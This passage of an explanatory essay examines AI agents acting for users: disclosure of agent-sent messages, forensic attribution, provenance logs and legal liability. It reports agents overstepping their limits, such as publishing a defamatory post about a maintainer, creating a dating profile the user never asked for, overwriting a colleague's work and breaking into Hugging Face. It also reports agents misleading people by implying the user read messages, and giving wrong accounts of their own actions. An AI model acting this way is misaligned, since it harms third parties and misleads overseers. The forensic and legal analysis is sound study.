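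Luo's instruction was broad enough for an agent to think it covered a dating site, though he hadn't expected that. The case also shows a limit of disclosure. Visitors to MoltMatch know that agents write the profiles, but they would still assume that Luo had asked for a date, and a label saying "written by AI" wouldn't have corrected that.

Another profile, "June Wu", was the third most wanted on the site, with nine matches. Its photos showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and hadn't consented. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing Chong's photos, because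 agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, the impersonation began with a person rather than the agent. Luo's case is the only one in AFP's report in which an agent made a profile without its user's knowledge.

### Out-of-office replies, secretaries and promises at night

An out-of-office reply also goes out while Maya is away, but it rarely misleads anyone, because she wrote it and says in it that she is away. Mail servers can mark such replies with a header called "Auto-Submitted", which an IETF document recommended in 2004, mainly to stop automatic responders from answering each other forever. Maya's agent could mark its emails similarly, although most people never look at headers.

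A secretary's letter is closer to the agent's message, because the secretary may have chosen the words and the recipient still takes them as the employer's. Initials or "p.p." beside the signature often show the arrangement. The comparison fails in a conversation. A secretary who answers the phone doesn't pretend to be the employer, whereas each reply an agent sends in Maya's chat implies that she has read the last message. An honest secretary would not have written "Yep, I'm here!" for an employer who was out, as Muse did to Robb's buyer.

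Suppose instead that Maya would have approved the message if someone had woken her. Her approval hardly matters for "The invoice test passes now", since Daniel can run the test. But "I've checked the fix and I'm happy with it" is false until she checks the fix, even if the agent correctly predicts that she would be happy with it and approve the message.

Apologies and promises depend even more on the speaker. If the agent writes "I'm sorry I was short with you yesterday", Daniel will believe that Maya thought about the quarrel and regretted it. She may regret it, but the message isn't evidence that she does. If the agent promises a report by Friday, Daniel may cancel his own plans to write it, even though Maya hasn't committed to anything and doesn't know about the promise. Whether it binds her legally is a separate question. She can make either message her own in the morning by reading it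 and telling Daniel that she stands by it.

### What happens to the people on the other end

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when an assistant built around one user involves other people. It finds 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by the study's own data. People who communicated with a user through an assistant's messages or actions were the second-largest group affected, with 41 of 123 entries, after people who shared an assistant, with 56.

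Some of these risks affect the user. Assistants gave outsiders more personal information than a task required, and a person negotiating with an agent could pressure it into revealing its user's limits. Other risks affect people who never chose to use an assistant. An agent that gathers information from colleagues can take up their time with too many questions, and one with access to a mailbox can draw sensitive conclusions about people by combining messages they wrote. In one case, someone posing as the user got an agent to broadcast false claims about another person.

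Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed one for another 70. The tested measures that gave affected people some control over their exposure dealt mainly with cameras and microphones. Clearer disclosure that an AI was involved was among the proposals. These counts describe what researchers have studied and don't measure how often harm occurs, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. Chen and colleagues also didn't assess benefits, such as a faster answer for the recipient.

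Older experiments suggest that people judge a message differently once they think a machine wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of strangers discuss a policy question by chat, some with replies suggested by software. People who used the suggestions came across as more cooperative, but those whose partners suspected them of doing so came across as less cooperative, whether or not the suspicion was correct. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people describing a difficult situation felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

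These participants were dealing with strangers, but Daniel has known Maya for years, which could make him more forgiving or more hurt. The results explain why a user might prefer not to disclose the automation, because the unlabeled message works better as long as nobody suspects anything. Once Daniel has caught one automated message, he may start to doubt the ones Maya typed herself.

### What the law requires

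Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is a person or organization that develops a system and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents among the systems covered, and explains that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

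The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out that this was less than two weeks before the duty began. Under the guidelines, the first paragraph applies only if a system meets four conditions. It must be an AI system, which excludes fixed-rule automation such as preset quick answers, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm. An ordinary out-of-office reply should therefore fall outside the rule. The system must also be intended to interact with people, the communication must be direct, and an interaction must actually take place, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

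The agent's contact with Daniel is arguably indirect if it only drafts a message that Maya sends, but direct if it answers him itself. According to Conventus Law, a draft of the guidelines covered cases where a provider can't reliably tell whether an agent will interact with a person. It required the agent to identify itself whenever such contact was reasonably foreseeable. A message to a colleague is foreseeable for any agent that comes with a messaging tool, even a coding agent that its provider built to edit files rather than chat with the user's colleagues.

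None of this puts a duty on Maya. The first paragraph binds providers, and the Act exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's exception for open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50, so being open source doesn't exempt OpenClaw. Chat Data published its "no bot label" advertisement in May, before the duty applied. That feature would now be hard to defend when the recipients are in Europe, unless they learn about the AI in some other way. If a provider builds in a notice and a private user deletes it, the user doesn't appear to break this rule.

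Another paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. For systems already on the market, Reed Smith gives the deadline as 2 December 2026. The marking helps detection tools but doesn't by itself display anything to Daniel.

California's bot law, passed in 2018 and effective in July 2019, does bind users, but much more narrowly. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message's content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity doesn't come from a person. Maya's chat account doesn't meet that definition because she writes most of its messages herself, and the same is true of almost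 anyone who links an agent to a personal number. An agent's own account could meet it, even though recipients are less likely to mistake that agent for its owner.

### Whether to disclose every time

Daniel has reasons to want disclosure in every case. He may tell Maya something about his health that he wouldn't tell a program, and his reply could become input to a model on a company's servers. He might also check a fix more carefully if he knew that no human had looked at it. Maya can disclose this in a few words. If she doesn't, Daniel can find out only by asking, and the agent may be the one that answers.

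The case against a universal label is that people have always sent words they didn't write. Politicians read out speeches by others, and friends sign printed cards. If Maya reads a draft and chooses to send it as her own word, Daniel can hold her to it. Labeling that message "AI" could mislead him into thinking she hadn't seen it. And if every message that software has touched carries a label, readers will learn to ignore labels, including the few that should worry them.

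This second argument is convincing for messages that the user has read and sent. A few of these remain awkward, such as a condolence letter, which gets much of its value from the trouble the writer took. But the argument doesn't support messages sent under a standing permission. If Maya chose "always allow" for messages last month, she approved the use of a tool, not the sentence that Daniel receives at 02:10, and he has no reason to treat it as her word.

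When the agent sends a message Maya hasn't read, the message should say so, and not only that an AI wrote it. "Written with AI" would also be true of a draft she had corrected three times. Maya could have the harness add a fixed line to every message from an unattended run, so that the notice doesn't depend on the model's memory: "Sent automatically by Maya's agent. Maya hasn't read this." Daniel would then know to check the fix himself before building on it, and to hold anything private until she is awake.

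## Establishing afterwards who acted

Suppose Daniel finds that the 02:00 push overwrote a week of his work. Maya tells him she was asleep and her agent must have done it. The code server's log contains her account, her key and the time, but it would contain the same details if she had got up and run the command herself.

Attribution here means working out from evidence who or what carried out an act, not who is accountable for it. *AgentDFIR*, a small open-source tool for investigating agents, is meant to establish who instructed which agent to do what, through which tool and account, and to which resource. Daniel needs most of this information because the server's log would be the same whether the agent ran the command on Maya's instructions or as a result of reading a stranger's bug report.

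### The records and who could change them

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Could Maya or the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code server's log | The account, key, time and network address of the push | Whether a person or a program used the key | No, unless one of them can administer the server |
| Harness's transcript | Maya's instruction, each command and its output | Whether the file is complete | Both could |
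| Operating system's process records | Which program started Git | Why the model chose the command | Maya could if she administers the laptop, and so could an agent with the same rights |
| Network records | That the laptop contacted the model's provider just before the push | What they exchanged, because the traffic is encrypted | Not if somebody else runs the network |
| Model provider's log | The text that the model received and returned, and the paying account | What happened on the laptop | No |
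| Timing | Whether one person could have kept up the pace | Who gave the instruction | Both could, by choosing when to act |
| Writing style | Whether a model probably wrote the text | Who asked for it or approved it | Both could, by imitating another style |

Process records can distinguish Maya from her agent even when they share a key. If Git ran under a shell that Claude Code had started, the command came through the harness. If it ran under an ordinary terminal window, somebody probably typed it. The security company Elastic describes an investigation in which the programs directly under Claude Code were usually shells, which then started everything else. Someone normally has to turn on such detailed recording before the incident. If the agent sets up a scheduled job, the records may not link the job to the agent, because the operating system starts it. The records also won't show whether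 a bug report influenced the agent. *HANSARD* (2026) points out that influence through text leaves no trace at that level.

### What an agent leaves on the disk

The transcript usually contains the most detail. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, installed a February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies. The transcripts contained the user's messages and paired each tool call with its result. A separate history of scheduled runs helps investigators find actions that did not immediately follow a user message. In Maya's case, that history would show that a timer started the run.

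Transcripts are easy to misread. When OpenClaw's agent gives part of a task to a second agent, the second agent's transcript can label that instruction as coming from the "user". Someone who opened only that file might conclude that Maya had typed a request at 02:03.

Claude Code also keeps transcripts by default. According to *Lab Notes* (2026), a post on a security blog, these record the time, exact text and full output of each command. One simple request in the blogger's lab led to 97 commands. That is a lot to review, but it is far more informative than the server's single line. According to the security company Intrinsec, Codex saves the user's prompts with timestamps in a separate file. If Maya used Codex, a file with no prompts after midnight would support her story.

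A transcript is only weak evidence of whether the user or the agent acted, because either could have deleted a line from it. *Lab Notes* found that Claude Code's transcripts had no protection beyond ordinary file permissions.

Gruber and Hilgert describe a partial check for tool calls removed from an OpenClaw transcript. OpenClaw also writes a running log to a separate folder. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have removed it. Investigators need to get to the log quickly, because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old the next time its logging starts. The transcript of a deleted session can last longer, because OpenClaw only renames the file.

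Daniel also can't find out whether the agent was responsible by giving it the same instruction again. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, the same request for a reminder could lead the agent to create a scheduled job or to edit its checklist file. Even if a rerun left his work intact, the agent could have acted differently the first time.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest that once investigators have the records, they classify each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. Maya's push was probably derived from an ambiguous instruction.

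### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

If Daniel asked the agent what happened, the model would compose its answer after the fact from whatever text was in its context. The answer could be fluent and wrong, as Instinct's account of its own login was.

*AgentDFIR* grades the evidence for each action. An action is "reported" if only the model's text mentions it, "observed" if the transcript contains the tool call, and "corroborated" or "contradicted" if independent records from the computer or network confirm or conflict with it. If an agent writes "I pushed the fix" but the transcript contains no such command, the push remains "reported".

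The reasoning a model produces before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it wasn't written afterwards to excuse the action. But OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of leading models send summaries instead of the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert also cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that shaped their answers.

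### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request under a policy that requires human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Willison recounts that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him, "Judge the code, not the coder". An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun had apparently published the roughly 1,100-word post. The agent later published an apology.

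At first nobody claimed the agent, so Shambaugh examined its public activity, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The piece attacking him appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so the pattern is strong evidence that software was running the account. It shows much less about what the software was told to do, because an owner could have sent it a message at any point. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but learned little. The agent was often replying to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when users in the United States were active.

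The agent's comments didn't help establish who had acted. In one, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Their statement is in a later post by Shambaugh, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own scheduled tasks. When the agent told them about a comment, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

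The published statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences are denials. The operator didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

### How Shambaugh reached his odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
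|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction or approval | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts too quickly for a person working by hand, and they included invented facts. The operator's writing looked different, down to the type of apostrophe. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else. |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator was anonymous, could have invented the statement, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward. They may have wanted attention. |
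| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before, and a study suggested that people were behind many of the "agents" on Moltbook. |

Much of the evidence in the first row counts against a human impostor but not against an agent following its operator's instructions. The model would have produced the same kind of text at the same speed if the operator had typed "write a post attacking him", so the text and its speed don't help establish whether the agent was told to write the post or did so on its own.

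The evidence that does favor autonomy over direction is weaker. It includes the operator's denial, the agent's statement that guidance came only after the attack, and the apology. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog. Odds of nearly four to one for autonomy over direction are therefore a judgment that others could reasonably dispute. Gizmodo thought the evidence pointed to an agent that someone had directed. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted that an owner could easily prompt it to.

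Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that outsiders can't tell from a single public post whether an agent acted on its own, because a private instruction could have produced the same text at the same time. The one exception they allow is when an agent responds to news faster than a person could write and send an instruction. In that case it probably acted alone, but a slow response proves nothing. Their argument assumes that outsiders can't inspect the agent's configuration. The operator's complete transcript could have shown whether there was an order to attack, but Shambaugh had only the public record.

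The study behind the 5 percent is also weaker support than it looks. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) classified accounts by how regularly they posted, but Shambaugh cites the study as estimating that 54 percent of Moltbook's activity came from people masquerading as bots. Each account's score was the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 percent scored above 1.

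Human influence includes prompting a real agent, so the figure isn't a count of people posing as agents. An agent that wakes whenever someone mentions it could also post irregularly without human help. Li found some support for the method after Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular post.

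Shambaugh also couldn't tell who had written the combative lines in the agent's personality file, such as "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that line had appeared, and OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it. A dated history of the file might have shown who wrote them. *AgentDFIR* tries to reconstruct such a history for some agents' instruction files, tracing each line to the session that wrote it and to either a person's prompt or a tool's output.

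### A separate account with no known owner

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, as security advice often recommends. This protected the operator's personal data, but it also left Shambaugh not knowing whom to contact. He had to ask the agent's owner to come forward and prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. Posting the key proves that someone controls the account, but not that their story is true.

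*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents are hard to trace. The affected service can see what the agent did but not which model account was behind it. The model's provider has logs linked to that account but can't see what the agent did elsewhere. This gap slowed the response when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation this summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July.

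Chocron and colleagues propose using a marker to trace an agent to an account. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the model's provider to search its logs for that string in a narrow period. The provider can identify the account and warn or suspend its holder without revealing other customers' conversations.

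The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several providers so that no single provider could see everything the agent did. An investigator would have had to ask each provider for its logs. If the operator had run the model on their own computer, no provider would have had a log to search.

### Two opposite mistakes

When an agent and its user share an account, it is easy to blame the user for something the agent did. For example, Daniel sees Maya's name in the log and assumes that she overwrote his work, when her agent did. *Lab Notes* describes the user's side of this problem, which is that users are responsible for what their agents do but may not know about a particular action.

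The opposite mistake is to accept "my agent did it" as an excuse. Anyone with an agent installed can say this, and nothing in the server's log will disprove it. Maya could have typed the command herself. She could also have told the agent to run exactly that command, so that her statement would be true but leave out her own decision. Even if the agent chose the command without her knowledge, she may still be responsible for leaving it running with her key.

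Demanding more proof before blaming Maya makes Daniel's team less likely to blame her wrongly but more likely to clear her when she was responsible. How much proof the team needs depends on what it wants to do. It can cancel the key at once, because the key is dangerous whoever used it. Before disciplining Maya, it should at least compare the transcript with the laptop's process records. If she deleted the transcript after Daniel complained, that would count against her, though the harness may instead have removed it during routine cleanup.

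### Records that link permission to effect

Provenance is a record of how something came about. For an agent's action, it would link the user's permission, the agent, the tool, the credential and the effect. This information often exists already, but in separate logs that *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes as too coarse to establish responsibility. *Right to History* (2026) argues that developers have built software to limit agents but not to produce a lasting record that outsiders can check.

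Some designs focus on what the record contains. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes PROV-AGENT, which extends an existing web standard for provenance to cover prompts, responses and decisions. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a record should include the permissions in force at the time and the material the agent had read. In Maya's case, a record of what the agent had read could reveal a hostile bug report.

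Other designs make tampering visible. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Binalyze's *AI Agent Events* describes a collector that applies this method to agents' transcripts. It keeps only a fingerprint and a shortened, redacted excerpt of each prompt, which limits how much private text the investigation copies. Someone who controls the whole file can still hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless a copy of one exists elsewhere. The chain also can't show that an entry was false when the program wrote it.

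A minimal entry for Maya's push could look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T02:00:41Z",
  "started_by": "schedule",
  "permission": {
    "from": "maya",
    "given": "2026-12-01T18:04:10Z",
    "text": "Fix any test that fails overnight and tell the team"
  },
  "approval": "saved rule: git push",
  "agent": "maya-laptop-agent",
  "tool_call": "git push origin main",
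  "credential": "agent-key-7c1e",
  "effect": "main: 41d0 -> 9f2c",
  "previous_entry": "sha256:b83a"
}
```

The entry shows that a timer started the run, that Maya's last instruction was more than three days old, and that a saved rule allowed the push. The "effect" line lists the versions before and after the push, so Daniel can match the entry to the server's log and recover his work.

Two conditions make the entry useful as evidence. The agent needs its own key, which Maya doesn't use and which works only through a separate program that the agent can't alter. That program also has to write the entry and immediately send a copy to a log that neither Maya nor the agent can change. Daniel can then compare the two logs:

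| Key in the server's log | Matching entry | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Yes | The agent pushed, under the permission in the entry |
| The agent's | No | Someone or something used the agent's key outside the harness |
| Maya's | No | Maya pushed, or another program used her key |

The third row supports Maya's excuse only if her agent could still use her own key. If she administers the laptop, she could also alter the program and fake an entry before it reaches the team's log. A team that worries about this would have to run the program on a computer she doesn't control.

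Even an accurate entry wouldn't settle the whole dispute. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can't prove why an agent acted or whether the act matched what its user intended. The entry would establish that the agent overwrote Daniel's work while following Maya's instruction to fix a test, but he and Maya would still have to decide whether her instruction covered a push to the main version.

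## Who answers for what the agent did

Suppose Maya and Daniel agree that the agent overwrote his work while trying to fix a test. They still have to settle who answers for it. Attribution, in this legal sense, is about whose act it was, while liability is about who has to pay for the harm or face a penalty. The two don't always fall on the same person. An employer often pays for damage that an employee did, and a commit can be Maya's act without making her liable for anything.

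Daniel can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and has no money. He could seek compensation from Maya, the makers of the software, or anyone who misled the agent. If none of them covers the loss, he bears it himself.

### The agent as an instrument

One view is that the agent's acts are simply the user's:

1. A tool has no will of its own.
2. Whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does.
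3. An AI agent is a tool.
4. Therefore, the user is responsible for what the agent does.

The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, contain nearly this argument. They make the user of an automated program responsible for its results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, includes the same principle: if a program malfunctions in a way its user never anticipated, the user faces the same consequences as with any other instrument.

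The instrument view, which holds the user responsible for what the agent does, has practical advantages. The user chose to run the agent, benefits from it and is usually easier to find than anyone else. The view also rules out "my agent did it" as an excuse.

Its second premise is too broad, though. It is roughly right for contracts, but courts usually look for carelessness when harm is accidental. A driver whose brakes fail without warning normally isn't liable for the crash, even though they were using the car.

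The third premise is also open to doubt, since an agent, unlike a hammer, chooses what to act on. A defender can answer that many tools, such as fireworks, are unpredictable, and that the law usually requires more care from the people who use them. That's a good answer, but it makes the user responsible only for taking care, which is less than the argument was meant to prove.

### The agent as a representative with limits

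The rival comparison is with a human helper, such as the office manager who was told to bring down the rent. Like Maya's agent, the manager receives a goal and uses discretion to reach it. Under agency law, the firm is bound by deals it authorized and deals it led outsiders to believe it had authorized, but generally not by other deals the manager makes. If the comparison holds, courts should also treat an AI agent's acts beyond its authority separately from those within it. Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended a version of this view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011).

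The view explains why Yue's case seems different from Robb's. Yue had expressly forbidden the deletions, whereas Robb had pressed "allow always".

According to the *Restatement*, a program can't be an agent in the legal sense because it isn't a person. Supporters of applying agency law only need to borrow its rules by analogy, so this isn't a serious obstacle for them. A bigger problem is that an outsider can usually sue a human who claims authority they don't have, but can't collect damages from software. Whenever the user is excused from liability, the loss stays with someone who never chose to deal with an AI agent.

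Agency law also protects users less than they might hope. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even through acts the employer had banned. A delivery company that forbids speeding is still liable when its speeding driver hits a pedestrian on the way to a customer. If Maya's agent were treated like an employee, her instruction "never touch other people's work" might not protect her from liability.

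### The developer's share

Maya's instruction left nearly everything open, and the developers' choices largely determined how the agent filled the gaps. They trained the model, wrote the harness and picked the defaults. They can also see mistakes across many users and correct them once for everybody. If the cost of an accident should fall on those who can prevent it most cheaply, the developers should bear some of it. Tests by Qu, Zhang and colleagues support the claim that developers can prevent accidents, since the same model overstepped far more often in one harness than in another.

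Amazon made a related argument when it sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping assistant. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the shop.

One objection to holding the developer liable is that "the developer" is often several parties. Bird's agent combined Anthropic's model, an open-source harness and his own settings. Another is that only the user knows the circumstances in which the agent works. No developer can tell whether Maya's team lets people push small fixes straight to the main version. Heavy liability could also lead volunteers to stop publishing their code.

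These are reasons to divide responsibility rather than to exempt developers. Courts already divide it after car crashes, when a careless driver and the maker of faulty brakes can both owe money.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

Every US state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review by an individual. Two such programs can make a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of Ohio's version (Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction*). A program and a person can also make one. If Maya's agent bought something from an online shop at 02:00, neither side could escape the contract merely because no person had reviewed the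 purchase.

Under Section 9 of the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the Act's comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. A server log showing that Maya's key was used is therefore good evidence against her, but it isn't conclusive.

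UETA applies only to business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. It leaves the rest of contract law unchanged, so fraud that would defeat a paper contract also defeats an electronic one.

The definition fits Maya's agent well, since the agent starts actions without review. The reasoning behind the definition fits less well, because the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when its data fall within programmed limits. In its comments, the Conference foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and it left courts to adapt the definition.

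UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the error. It has no similar rule for an individual whose own agent orders 11 items instead of 1.

### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals with that problem. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted the text in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. The text expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can lead to different results.

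If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising outcome isn't enough on its own to escape attribution. However, an optional article offers relief when two conditions are both met:

- The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
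- The other party knew, or should have known, that the person didn't expect it.

Suppose Maya asks her agent for two monitors and it orders 200 for delivery to her flat. She may well be able to show she couldn't have expected this, and the shop should probably have noticed the mistake. If the agent orders three, the shop has no reason to suspect anything and can hold her to the deal.

This rule suits an agent that chooses its own steps better than UETA does, because it depends on people's expectations rather than the machine's programming. But it isn't clear what a user can "reasonably expect" of software whose maker warns that it makes mistakes. The protection could also shrink as well-publicized accidents make later ones easier to expect.

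The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals, adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out separate draft terms for businesses, but the institute hasn't approved them.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

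The best-known court decision on automated trades is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with almost no offers. B2C2's program then sold ether at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

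Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Programs can't know anything, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from the time he wrote the code until the trades. It found that he hadn't set out to exploit other people's errors, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have considered what an honest trader would have thought on discovering the trades, which in his view was that something had gone badly wrong.

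The majority's test depends on a deterministic program, whose author fixed the response to each situation in advance. If Maya's agent makes an offer at 02:00, no programmer chose the price. A court might look instead at her instruction, at what the developer knew about such errors, or at the agent's transcript, and each could lead to a different result. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply to agents because it requires only a human who learns of the deal afterwards.

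Automated statements have raised fewer difficulties. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This test works for software that generates its own wording, because nobody has to decide what the program intended. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and an airline owes its customers more care than Maya owes most people she writes to.

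### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop can also object to the agent using the account at all. In the US, such disputes often involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. It carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon's terms required AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant did neither. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into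 the shop, and it sued that November.

In March, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At a hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

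On 4 August the court chose a different analogy. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not the assistant, accesses Amazon in the sense of the CFAA. The court therefore found that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the law and lifted the order. The judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

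The same court had reached the opposite result in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016. Power had members' consent to use their Facebook accounts, but broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The judges treated that case as different because Comet's users reach Amazon through their own computers. That reasoning favors a local agent like Maya's. Muse and OpenAI's dots, which run mainly on company computers, look more like Power.

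The ruling applies less clearly to unattended work. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. A task that Maya scheduled last week still follows her direction. It is harder to say the same of an OpenClaw check that runs every half hour with no checklist, because she never chose what it should do.

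The court ruled only on access under the CFAA and a similar California law. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's analysis, points out that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might bring its claims against the user.

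Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026), Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. On 1 December, Eslinger (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026) reported that the trial judge had dropped some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, though Amazon still has to prove them.

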